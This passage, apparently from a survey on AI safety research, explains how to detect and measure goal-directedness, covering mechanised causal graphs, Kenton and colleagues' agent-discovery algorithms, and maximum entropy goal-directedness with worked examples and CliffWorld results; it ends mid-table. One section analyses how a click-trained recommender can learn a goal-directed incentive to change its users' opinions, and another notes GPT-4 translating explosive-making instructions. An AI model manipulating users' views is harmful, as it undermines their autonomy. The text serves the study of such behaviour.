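The second objection is that compression depends only on what a system does, so it may classify a system as an agent when its behaviour is optimal by accident. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is perfect for reducing the flow of water, but it isn't trying to do so.

Whether the rock passes depends on the version of the test. Strictly speaking, a rock has only one possible output, so every hypothesis predicts it with certainty and the probability of "agent" stays at one half. Suppose instead that the rock could do four things and always does the one that blocks the pipe, and that blocking the pipe is one of four candidate goals. This is the ten-step example with one context, and the gridworld formulas give odds of 6.5 to 1 for "agent". After a hundred steps, the odds are about 440 to 1. Kenton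 and colleagues' objection therefore holds for the formulas as the experiments used them.

The reason is again the device formula. It treats every possible mix of the four actions as equally likely in advance, so the probability it assigns to the rock's one action rises only gradually. Suppose an observer also includes the rule "always do the same thing". If each of the four constant rules has a weight of 1/4 and the same uncertainty about errors as the agent, the two likelihoods are equal and the probability that the rock is an agent returns to one half. A prior based on description length favours the device further, because "stay there" is one of the shortest programs there is, while a goal has to specify what water is and which way it should not go. The agent's odds can't exceed 2 to the power of the length of "stay there", so the rock does not pass as an agent under this prior.

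Vanessa Kosoy's 2023 definition, which Xu and Rivera restate, makes this easy to see. For each goal, it takes the length of the shortest policy that achieves the goal at least as well as the system does, then subtracts the combined length of the goal and the assumed description of the world. The system's score is the largest difference over all goals. The rock's own rule does as well as the rock for every goal, so the score can't be higher than the length of that rule, which is tiny.

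The same bound applies to the mouse with one choice to make. Its rule is also very short, so its score is very small. A compression test that excludes the rock because the rock's rule is short also has to exclude very simple agents, so adjusting the prior can't meet both of Kenton and colleagues' objections.

Filan had similarly granted that a direct description of the bottle cap is simpler, but he was uncomfortable with this reply, because a system that is suboptimal in complicated ways should surely still count as an optimizer even if its source code makes it easy to predict. His second example, the liver, is harder to dismiss. A liver is complicated, and its owner could not earn any money without it. Given how the rest of the body works, the liver could do hardly anything that would make its owner much richer. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing its owner's bank balance.

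Compression gives only a partial answer here. A commenter on Filan's post suggested that health summarizes what the liver does better than the bank balance does, and a mixture over goals would give health most of the weight. But the liver would still count as an agent, with health as its goal. If the computation used for planning isn't counted, an observer with a full model of the body could derive much of the liver's chemistry from that goal, whereas a direct description of the chemistry is long.

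Luck is an implausible explanation for behaviour this complicated. If a system has to choose among four actions in each of ten unrelated situations, a random rule has about a one in a million chance of picking the best action every time. A constant rule such as the rock's is right by luck one time in four. Behaviour that is both complicated and close to optimal is usually the product of selection, which in the liver's case is evolution. So a high score on the compression test is good evidence that something selected the behaviour for its results, but weaker evidence that the system itself is directed at them.

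*Agents and Devices* requires no further evidence, because it defines agency by which description is useful. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that purely behavioural tests are not enough, since systems with the same outward behaviour can differ greatly inside, and that assessing agency also requires understanding what a system could do under different conditions. For AI safety, the most important case is a trained network. Training kept the parameters that scored well, so the network's behaviour may closely fit a simple goal in every situation observed but not in others. Kenton and colleagues propose asking whether a system would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock in the pipe would not, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

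## Agents as systems that would adapt if their actions had other effects

Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The definition builds on Dennett's idea that an agent is "moved by reasons". An agent acts as it does because of the outcome it expects, so it would act differently if it knew that the action would lead to a different outcome. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

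The main argument for this definition is that it tests whether a system would adapt its behaviour to its goal, which a record of what it did does not show. Suppose two shops both charge £10 for the same product, one because that price maximises its profit and the other because its founder liked round numbers. If £10 happens to be the best price, their sales records are identical, and any test based only on those records must classify both shops the same way. If customers then become more price-sensitive and both shops learn of it, only the profit-maximising shop changes its price.

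Very simple agents can pass this test. A mouse with a single choice between left and right has a policy too short to compress, but that policy can still change when the cheese moves. The definition also correctly implies that Filan's liver is not optimizing its owner's bank balance, since the liver would carry on with the same chemistry if that made its owner poorer. Kenton and colleagues therefore propose adaptation as a test of whether a system's influence on something is goal-directed or only incidental.

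Adaptation also matters for safety because a system that adapts will find another way to reach the same outcome when its usual actions stop working, whereas a system that only has habits will keep repeating them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) similarly notes that a thermostat controls the temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. To keep succeeding when they change, a system would need a model of the world to track what each mechanism does.

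### Mechanised causal graphs

To test the definition experimentally, we need to represent a change in how the world works separately from a change in what happens on one occasion. Kenton and colleagues illustrate their way of doing this with a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right (D). It may slip, so its position afterwards (X) may not be the one it chose. Its utility (U) is 1 if it finds cheese there and 0 otherwise. In an ordinary causal graph, arrows run from D to X and from X to U.

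A **mechanised causal graph** gives each of these ordinary variables a **mechanism variable**, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of X is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism of U is the rule for placing the cheese, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. The graph can also contain arrows between mechanisms, which show that one responds to another. Causal modellers usually assume there are no such arrows. For example, the law that relates altitude to air temperature is the same in a flat country as in a mountainous one. Decision rules break this assumption, because an agent chooses its rule based on the other mechanisms.

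An experimenter can change a single outcome by picking up the mouse after it moves and putting it on the left, which gives the mouse no chance to adapt. The experimenter can also change a mechanism by making the floor more slippery in every trial, and the mouse can then learn about the change and adjust its decision rule. To measure that rule, the experimenter has to watch many trials (strictly, infinitely many) after the mouse has finished learning.

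An arrow from the cheese to the mouse's decision rule stands for learning from earlier rounds, so it does not run backwards in time, even though the mouse decides before it finds anything in the current round. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms and receives a reward. The payout rates affect the reward in round one, and that reward affects the program's policy in round two. If the modeller leaves the first round's arm and reward out of the graph, a direct arrow remains from the payout rates to the later policy. The modeller then merges each mechanism's copies from the two rounds into one variable, which gives the mechanised graph.

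### When the best move flips

Let p be the probability that the mouse moves as it intended, and q the probability that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by moving right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is there, which has probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If it chooses left, the probability is

(1 − p)q + p(1 − q).

The first minus the second is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Right is the better choice when this product is positive and left when it is negative.

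| | Cheese usually on the right (q > ½) | Cheese usually on the left (q < ½) |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse usually moves as intended (p > ½) | Choose right | Choose left |
| Mouse usually slips (p < ½) | Choose left | Choose right |

In the original example p is 0.75 and q is 0.9, so choosing right finds the cheese 70 per cent of the time and choosing left 30 per cent. Lowering either q to 0.1 or p to 0.25 reverses these figures. If both are lowered, choosing right is still better.

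If an experimenter moves the cheese while holding the ice fixed, the mouse's decision rule changes, so the experimenter draws an arrow from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule. Changing the ice while holding the cheese fixed also changes the rule, so the experimenter draws an arrow from the ice to the decision rule. No arrows run the other way, because changing the mouse's rule doesn't affect the ice or where the cheese tends to be.

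Many changes produce no response. Raising p from 0.75 to 0.95 improves the mouse's chances from 70 to 86 per cent, but right is still the better choice. If p is exactly ½, the mouse lands on either side at random whatever it chooses, so it has no reason to care where the cheese is. An experimenter who tried only these changes would wrongly conclude that the mouse does not adapt. A failure to respond counts against agency only if the change gave the system a reason to act differently and the system could find out about the change. The test is therefore better at confirming that something is an agent than at ruling it out.

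### Telling ends from means

The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but it wants only the cheese. To distinguish what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means, Kenton and colleagues cut a variable off from its downstream effects and check whether the agent still adapts to it. They do this by changing the mechanisms of all the variables directly downstream so that those variables no longer depend on their causes. The test requires that the agent be able to learn about the cut.

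Take an arrow from the mechanism of some variable W to the mechanism of another variable V. It is a **terminal edge** if it passes two tests:

- After the experimenter cuts W off from its effects, V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism. This shows that W matters in itself, and not only through what it leads to.
- After the experimenter cuts V off from its effects, V's mechanism no longer responds to W's mechanism. This shows that V was responding for the sake of its effects.

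The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's decision rule passes both tests. U has no downstream effects to cut, so the mouse still responds to where the cheese is. But if the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, every choice is equally good and the mouse has no reason to adapt to the cheese's location.

The arrow from the ice to the decision rule fails. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse is standing, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, because it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

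### From experiments to a diagram of agents

Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm finds the mechanised graph. It picks two variables, fixes all the others by intervention, and varies one of the two. If the second variable's distribution changes under at least one setting of the fixed variables, the algorithm draws an arrow to it from the varied one. It repeats this for every pair in both directions, then applies the cutting tests to the arrows between mechanisms.

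Another algorithm converts the result into a **game graph**, a game theory diagram in which every variable is a decision, a utility or chance. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through a chain. The mouse example has one terminal edge, from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule, so the algorithm labels D a decision, U a utility and X chance, and finds one agent. If X causes Y and Y causes Z, but none of their mechanisms responds to any other, the algorithm finds no agents.

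A third algorithm goes in the opposite direction, from a game graph to a mechanised one. It relies on a rule that *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) restates for agents that respond optimally to one another. Under this rule, an arrow runs from a mechanism to a decision rule exactly when the best decision rule depends on that mechanism. A researcher who trusts a game graph can use this algorithm to work out which changes the agents should respond to.

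Running all these experiments could take a long time. Commenting on Kenton and colleagues' Alignment Forum summary of the work, Kenton guessed that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, though he said he hadn't considered it in great detail. The number of pairs does grow that way, but to rule out an arrow, the published algorithm has to try every combination of settings of the remaining variables. Ten variables and their ten mechanisms make 380 ordered pairs. Even with only two settings per variable, a single pair could require 2¹⁸ combinations, or about 260,000. Faster methods exist if the experimenter is willing to assume more about the system, and Kenton suggested merging variables when the running time is too long.

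### What the theorem guarantees

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms recover the correct game graph under five assumptions:

1. Draw a line from each decision to every utility of the same agent that it affects, leaving out effects that pass through another of that agent's utilities. Each agent's decisions and utilities then form one connected group, which contains at least one of each and has no link to any other agent's group.
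2. Whatever mechanisms the experimenter changes, every agent maximises its expected utility at every decision, given the rules the other agents follow.
3. Each agent has a fixed order of preference among equally good decision rules, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Terminal edges enter only the mechanisms of decisions.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way.

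Theorem 1 says that if a system is a game of this kind, the algorithms return exactly its causal arrows, decisions, utilities and agents.

The proof constructs an experiment that would reveal each decision. Suppose an agent makes a decision D and cares about a utility U. Some causal path leads from D to U, because the agent's decisions and utilities form a connected group. The experimenter can make every variable on the path copy the one before it, so that U is 1 if D is 1 and 0 if D is 0, and can stop D from affecting anything off the path. An agent that maximises utility will set D to 1. If the experimenter then reverses the last step, so that U is 1 only when D is 0, the agent will switch, even when U has been cut off from everything downstream. But if the experimenter cuts D off from its effects, all decision rules become equally good, and the agent has no reason to switch. The arrow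 from U's mechanism to D's is therefore terminal, and the algorithm labels both variables correctly.

The algorithm labels no other variable as a utility. Suppose W is not a utility, and the experimenter cuts it off from its effects while holding every mechanism fixed except W's own and the agent's rule. Changing W's mechanism can then affect only W. Since no agent cares about W for its own sake, no decision rule responds, and no terminal edge leaves W's mechanism. The algorithm also sorts decisions and utilities by agent correctly, because terminal edges link each agent's decisions and utilities to one another and not to those of other agents.

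The proof that no other variable is labelled a *decision* is much shorter, because this follows directly from the fourth assumption. The theorem shows that if a system contains optimizing agents, and nothing else in it behaves like one, the experiments will identify them. It does not show that everything with an incoming terminal edge is an agent. The result is useful to a researcher who wants to know which of several candidate diagrams of a system is right, but it isn't an independent argument for the definition.

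Kenton and colleagues also give conditions weaker than perfect optimization under which the method finds a decision, though it may also label some other variables as decisions. The model must include the agent's utility or a variable on the causal path to it, and that variable must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to make changes that alter the best policy and that the agent can respond to. A mouse that learns imperfectly can meet these conditions.

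### An actor and a critic

Some reinforcement learning systems consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues model a single step of such a system. The critic outputs a list of predictions Q, one for each action. The actor picks an action A and receives a score Y, the critic's prediction for that action. The action leads to a state S, which determines the true reward R. The critic's score is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when its prediction matches the reward.

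Suppose one action leads to a reward of 5 and another to a reward of 3. The critic learns to predict 5 and 3, and the actor takes the action worth 5. The experimenter then swaps the states that the two actions lead to. If the experimenter holds the critic's predictions fixed, the actor makes the same choice, because its score depends only on those predictions. If the critic can relearn, its predictions change to 3 and 5, and the actor switches. The mechanised graph therefore has an arrow from the state mechanism to the critic's rule but none to the actor's rule, which responds to the state mechanism only through the critic's rule. The terminal edges link the actor and the critic each to its own score, and the algorithm finds two agents.

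This result answers a challenge from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about causal diagrams, which can help to predict what a system has an incentive to influence. In 2019, Christiano pointed out that a seemingly reasonable diagram of an actor-critic system shows only the critic as an agent. Neither the state nor the reward lies between the critic's decision and its score in that diagram, so the analysis implies that the system isn't trying to influence either of them. In practice it is, because training the actor and critic together produces a system that seeks reward. Kenton and colleagues attribute the error to the diagram, which doesn't show the actor as an agent. Correcting the diagram isn't enough to produce the right answer, because the existing method for analysing incentives covers only one agent at a time.

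Leaving the critic and the two scores out of the model gives a simpler diagram, in which a single agent chooses A to maximise R. Kenton and colleagues described this diagram as accurate but less detailed, without proof. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) later proved it. The paper defines a simple causal model as a faithful summary of a detailed one if every intervention on the detailed model's mechanisms that has a counterpart in the simple model gives the same distribution of outcomes in both. The single-agent diagram meets this condition, so the two-agent and one-agent descriptions are both correct, and the choice between them depends on how much detail the modeller wants.

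Jørgensen and colleagues also show when a group cannot form an agent. If constant utility functions are allowed, any variable counts as an agent on their definition, because every choice is then equally good. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two circumstances. They prove that if none of a candidate agent's parts ever adapts its mechanism, the whole cannot be a non-trivial agent, provided the summary keeps all the detail in what the decision depends on.

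### A recommender with a model of its users

Recommendation systems that maximise clicks may push people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues proposed that the system instead maximise the clicks *predicted* by a model of the user's original opinions, so that a change in the user's actual opinions could not raise its score. In an ordinary causal graph of this design, no path runs from the recommendation through the user's changed opinions to the score. Everitt and colleagues concluded that the system had no incentive to change anyone's opinions.

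Kenton, Everitt and colleagues found that the conclusion depends on where the user model comes from. Developers commonly train such a model on the clicks of past users, who had themselves seen recommendations and reacted to them. If people reacted differently, the click records would differ, and so would the predictions used to score the recommender. A recommender trained on the new score would then learn a different policy. The mechanised graph therefore contains a path from the way people's opinions respond to content, through the scoring rule, to the recommender's decision rule. By the adaptation test, the recommender influences its users in a goal-directed way. If the developers instead derive the predictions in a way that doesn't depend on how users react, the path disappears. The ordinary graph is the same in both cases.

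The example also shows why a terminal edge has to pass both cutting tests. The scoring rule responds to changes in people's reactions, but the score has no downstream effects in this model, so the rule's response doesn't depend on any such effects. The arrow into the rule is therefore not terminal, and the algorithm doesn't classify the rule as an agent's decision.

The path shows only that the recommender's policy depends on how people react. Whether and how strongly the policy pushes people towards extremes depends on what they click. But the example does undermine the general method of analysing incentives with an ordinary graph. Kenton and colleagues conclude that researchers can trust this method only if no mechanism other than a decision rule responds to another mechanism. Systems that learn their scoring rules from data often break this condition.

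### Two agents the method gets wrong

The requirement that each agent's decisions and utilities form a separate connected group excludes more cases of interest than any of the other four assumptions. Kenton and colleagues give two of these cases.

The algorithm gives the wrong answer for the assistance game, a model in which a robot helps a person whose preferences it doesn't fully know and must infer from the person's actions. Because both receive the same utility, terminal edges run from that utility to the decisions of both, and the algorithm classifies them as a single agent. This is a serious error for AI safety, since the point of the model is that the robot lacks information the person has. Kenton and colleagues consider the mechanised graph correct and blame the step that assigns decisions to agents. They suggest that looking for loops among the decision rules might fix it. The assistance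 game has a loop because the person's best way of signalling a preference depends on how the robot interprets signals, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how the person signals. A single agent that remembered everything it had seen would not have such a loop.

In the other case, the method misses an agent because the agent's utility isn't downstream of its decision. For example, a shop's night guard might be able to photograph a burglar but not prevent a theft. The burglar cares whether a guard is on duty but can't see one from outside. On any given night, the guard's presence makes no difference to what the shop loses. Over time, a policy of posting guards deters burglars, so the owner has a good reason to adopt it. But the algorithm fixes the burglar's decision rule while it tests the owner's. This makes deterrence impossible, so the owner has no reason to respond to anything,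 and the algorithm labels both the owner's decision and utility as chance.

Systems that choose a policy for its effect on other agents may be more common among AI systems than among people. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses the same kind of graph to compare theories of rational choice. Its main example is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expects the player to leave the second box. Causal decision theory evaluates each action by its effects and recommends taking both boxes, since the prediction has already happened. Functional decision theory evaluates each decision rule by its effects, including those on the prediction, and recommends taking only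 the closed box. People seldom meet such predictors, but AI systems may, because other agents can copy or inspect their weights. An AI system that learned to choose its decision rule in this way would violate the assumptions behind Theorem 1, and Kenton and colleagues leave open which systems learn to do so.

### Attempts to test trained systems

Later researchers have taken up the definition more often than the algorithms. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its notion of "functional agency" on the definition but reports no experiment. Jørgensen and colleagues ran an experiment with simulated voters, in which five countries with 1,000 citizens between them vote on how much to pollute. The researchers change the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, then test how well a model that treats each country as a single agent predicts the new pollution levels. When each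 country adopts the median vote, the model's error is 89 per cent lower than that of a baseline that assumes no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decides for the country, which makes the country hard to describe as having a goal of its own, the model does 9 per cent worse than the baseline.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing this definition on trained AI systems, but it tests for particular intentions and assumes that the system can adapt. Following Kenton and colleagues, it treats an agent as something that maps changes in its environment to policies. Roughly, a system intended an outcome if it would have behaved differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, someone who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow without water.

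They apply this test to results from CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, it kept running to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for running there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end when the coin was directly in front of it, so by this test it had intended to get the coin. Checking the full definition was infeasible because it requires testing many combinations of outcomes.

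They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. A user wrote that they thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call emergency services. When the message added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin instead. According to the test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user an ambulance. In another exchange, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test absurdly implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More plausibly, the added sentence drew attention to what the text was about. Telling a language model about a change also alters its input in other ways, and a different response could be due to the information or to those other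 differences.

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) turned the test into multiple-choice questions for a range of language models. For instance, a model might recommend a painkiller for a headache and then learn that the user has already taken one. It scores a point if its first choice was helpful and it then switches to a different helpful option. The smallest models scored lowest, while GPT-4 and the largest Claude, Llama and Mistral models of the time had nearly perfect scores. These results show that larger models adapt their advice more consistently, but they are weaker evidence of an intention to help, because the smaller models may simply have understood the questions less well. In all these tests the trained network stayed the same and only its input changed, so one could also describe the responses as parts of a single fixed policy.

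No published study appears to have run the algorithms of *Discovering Agents* on a trained neural network. The method remains mainly a tool for thought experiments and for checking diagrams of systems that researchers already understand. Everitt wrote in the forum discussion that the work's main value was conceptual clarification, and that whether practical algorithms existed was "almost irrelevant". A more basic obstacle than the resources required is that real systems don't come with their variables already sorted into mechanisms and outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the definition doesn't specify what makes a variable a mechanism.

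For these reasons, no one has yet used the causal definition to estimate how common learned optimizers are. It would also count different systems than the internal-search definition does. A simple bandit algorithm, for example, adapts to new consequences by trial and error, without comparing options internally. A system that does search can fail to adapt if it never updates the world model it searches with. Most trained policies are frozen once training ends, and Kenton and colleagues hold that such a policy is generally not an agent by itself, but that the policy and the process that trained it together are one.

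## Maximum entropy goal-directedness: agency as a matter of degree

The algorithms in Kenton and colleagues' *Discovering Agents* sort systems into agents and non-agents. MacDermott and colleagues wanted to measure how goal-directed a system is instead. Dennett's intentional stance can improve predictions a lot or a little. The description "wants cheese" fits a mouse that goes to the cheese four times in five less well than one that always does, but better than one that wanders at random. A yes-or-no classification has to group the first mouse with one of the other two.

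A number would also be more useful in practice, if a program can compute it. Developers could use it to compare successive versions of a model. Some researchers have urged building AI systems that don't pursue goals, and anyone trying to do so could use the number to check whether they had succeeded.

**Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG)** is a proposed measure of how much better than chance an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function with whatever level of competence best fits those choices.

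Goal-directedness is hard to measure partly because utility functions have no natural scale. Doubling every utility, or adding ten to each, leaves the preferences unchanged, so it shouldn't change the score. The forum post *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a forerunner of MEG, reviewed earlier proposals and found none that worked. Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure takes the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, and converts it to bits. The second best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because 2/8 is ¼. But this uses only the ranking, so second place scores the same whether it is nearly as good as first or nearly as bad as last. Measuring utility from the worst outcome upwards fixes that, but adding an imaginary outcome that is terrible and never happens can then push the score towards zero. A third proposal, based on work by John Wentworth, gives twice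 as many bits when the utilities double.

### From a goal to a prediction

"The mouse wants cheese" doesn't give a probability for each move. Orseau and colleagues got probabilities by assuming a constant error rate. MacDermott and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, by which an observer chooses the most random distribution that fits what they know, because any other choice adds an assumption. Entropy measures randomness as −Σ p ln p. It is 0.69 for a fair coin, 0.50 for a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and 0 for a coin that always lands heads.

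The calculation has four steps:

1. List every expected utility that some policy could attain.
2. For each one, find the most random policy that attains it. These policies represent the same goal pursued at different levels of competence.
3. Choose the policy from this family that best predicts the system's choices.
4. Subtract the score of a prediction that gives every action the same probability.

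In symbols, where A is the number of available actions and π is the system's policy,

MEG(π) = max over π* in the family of E_π [ Σ ( ln π*(a | s) − ln(1/A) ) ].

The sum is over the system's decisions, and the expectation is over what happens when the system follows π. The unit is the nat, the equivalent of the bit for natural logarithms.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. For a single decision like this, the most random policies all have the form

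P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

The **rationality parameter** β sets how competent the policy is. The choice is random at β = 0, and the policy approaches optimal as β grows. β = ln 2 fits this mouse best, giving a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8 of going to the cheese. The expected log-likelihood is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for chance. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a log-likelihood of 0 and a MEG of 0.69.

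Most systems make a series of decisions and learn something between one and the next. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extended the maximum entropy principle to this case. Causal entropy adds up the randomness of each action given only what the system has observed so far. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the ordinary entropy of the whole history also includes the randomness of the world, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. It would make the model mouse prefer icy ground to dry ground just because its path across the ice is harder to predict.

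Ziebart and colleagues also gave a reason to choose the most random policy. They proved that if an observer knows only certain averages of the behaviour, such as its average utility, predicting with the maximum causal entropy policy gives the smallest worst-case loss.

### What the score depends on

Gleave and Toyer's derivation implies that, in a Markov decision process, the log-likelihood of behaviour under one of these policies depends on the behaviour only through its total utility. So for a known utility function, two systems with the same expected utility have the same MEG. Their MEG equals the entropy of random behaviour minus the entropy of the most random policy with the same expected utility, which for the first mouse is 0.69 − 0.50.

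Suppose a mouse always goes right when the cheese is on the right, but goes left only 60 per cent of the time when the cheese is on the left. It also gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time, so its MEG is again 0.19. An observer who knew the mouse's habits could predict its moves 0.36 nats better than chance. The difference comes from a preference for the right that has nothing to do with cheese, so MEG correctly leaves it out.

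Scale invariance follows from fitting β. If the utilities double, the best β halves and the predicted behaviour stays the same. If β were fixed at 1 instead, doubling the utilities would raise the log-likelihood of the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018 and lower that of the 80 per cent mouse from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than chance.

MEG is never negative, because random behaviour belongs to the family. It can't exceed ln A per decision, and it reaches that limit when the system follows the only optimal policy. If several policies are optimal, following one of them is weaker evidence of a goal and gives a lower score.

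The maximum therefore grows with the number of decisions. Over four independent trials the 80 per cent mouse scores 0.77, more than the perfect mouse scores in one trial. This makes sense for a measure of evidence, but it is awkward for counting learned optimizers, which requires a cut-off. A fixed cut-off would include mediocre systems simply because they make many decisions. Dividing the score by its maximum avoids this, and gives the 80 per cent mouse 28 per cent and the perfect mouse 100 per cent.

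A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | ∞ | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0% | −∞ | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident. Losing every game of chess against a beginner takes about as much understanding of chess as winning every game. They grant that one could instead call the cheese-avoiding mouse negatively goal-directed by multiplying the score by −1 whenever a system does worse than chance. The sign matters most when the goal is given in advance, because an observer who searches over possible goals will find "avoid the cheese" anyway.

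Comparing with chance also has a drawback, because a high score rules out chance but not a simple habit. A wind-up toy that always turns left gets the maximum score of 0.69 for the goal of being on the left. The agents-and-devices scheme would compare that goal with the rule "turn left" as an explanation, but MEG compares it only with random movement.

### Computing it

For a longer task, the program works backwards from the last decision, using what Ziebart and colleagues describe as a softened version of the standard method for finding optimal policies. The value of an action is

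Q(s, a) = E [ immediate utility + V(next state) ],

and the value of a state is

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ_a exp(β Q(s, a)).

At the last decision there is no next state, so Q is the immediate utility. The policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)).

The standard method would set V(s) to the value of the best action, while the softened version adds a bonus for having alternatives. With β = 1, a state with one action worth 1 and another worth 0 has a value of 1.31, and a state with two actions worth 1 has a value of 1.69. With β = 10, the values are 1.00 and 1.07, so the bonus almost disappears as competence rises. Mistakes that lose a lot of value are also less probable under this policy than mistakes that lose little, whereas Orseau and colleagues' error rate treats all mistakes alike.

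The program finds the best β by repeated adjustment. The slope of the predictive score is

E_π[U] − E_β[U],

the utility the system gets minus the utility the model policy gets. If the system does better than the model, β goes up, and if it does worse, β goes down. The 80 per cent mouse has an expected utility of 0.6. Starting from β = 0 and adding the full difference each time, the program moves to 0.60, 0.66 and 0.68, and settles at ln 2, or 0.69. The score has a single peak in β, so the program can't get stuck on a lower one. For a perfect mouse β rises forever, but the score still approaches 0.69.

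For this, the observer needs to be able to run other policies in the same environment, but doesn't need a causal graph. A record of past behaviour alone isn't enough.

If the system's policy is unknown, the observer can average over recorded runs instead. MacDermott and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, which is true for any β chosen in advance but not for a β picked because it fits the record best. A mouse that chooses by tossing a coin has a MEG of 0, but after one trial its estimated MEG is 0.69 whichever way it went, because one of the two extreme values of β fits a single choice perfectly. The error shrinks as the record grows, but it can be much larger when the observer also fits a whole utility function.

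### When the goal is unknown

Often the observer doesn't know what the system might be pursuing. For example, they may suspect that a recommender is trying to change its users' preferences without knowing in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, such as every utility function over some chosen target variables. The result depends heavily on which variables the observer chooses. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, scale invariance leaves only three possibilities to check: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it, and not caring.

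For larger classes the utility function can be a neural network. The program adjusts the network's parameters θ along with β, using the slope

E_π[∇_θ U] − E_β[∇_θ U].

This raises the utility of places the system visits more often than the model does, and lowers the utility of places it visits less. Ordinary maximum causal entropy methods for inverse reinforcement learning do something similar, but their original justification covers only utilities that are weighted sums of given features. Gleave and Toyer note that it no longer applies when the utility function is a neural network. MEG's justification still applies, because MEG constrains only the expected utility, whatever form the utility function has. However, the search over θ is no longer guaranteed to find the global maximum, so the result is a lower bound on the true score.

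MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about what they call pseudo-terminal goals. Let T be something the system might ultimately care about and S a set of intermediate variables. If an observer who knows S would learn nothing more about T from the system's decisions, then the system's MEG towards S is at least as high as its MEG towards T.

The proof converts any utility function over T into one over S, by giving each value of S the average utility of what follows from it:

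U_S(s) = Σ_t P(t | s) U_T(t).

Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so the two produce the same family of predictions. The observer may find an even better predictor among the other utility functions over S.

Evidence of long-term goals shows up early. If a system's decisions affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, a system with a goal for next week must look at least as goal-directed about tomorrow as about next week. But this means MEG can't distinguish a goal for tomorrow from a means to a later goal. Kenton and colleagues' cutting tests are meant to make that distinction.

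The condition on S is essential. The mouse can only get the cheese by being in the right place, but its position alone doesn't meet the condition, because whether it gets the cheese also depends on where the cheese is. A perfect mouse ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time. Assuming that it prefers one side doesn't predict its behaviour better than chance, so its MEG towards its own position is 0, while its MEG towards the cheese is 0.69. Its MEG towards its position and the cheese's location together is also 0.69.

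### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the algorithms on CliffWorld, a grid four squares high and ten wide. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On 30 per cent of moves, wind also pushes the agent up one square. The reward is +10 in a goal square, −10 in a cliff square and −1 elsewhere.

In one experiment, "Measuring Goal-Directedness" enlarges the goal from one square to four and computes the maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of the optimal policy for each version. It does this first for the true reward, and then for the best utility function a small neural network could find. The scores for the network's utility functions are averages over several runs.

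| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
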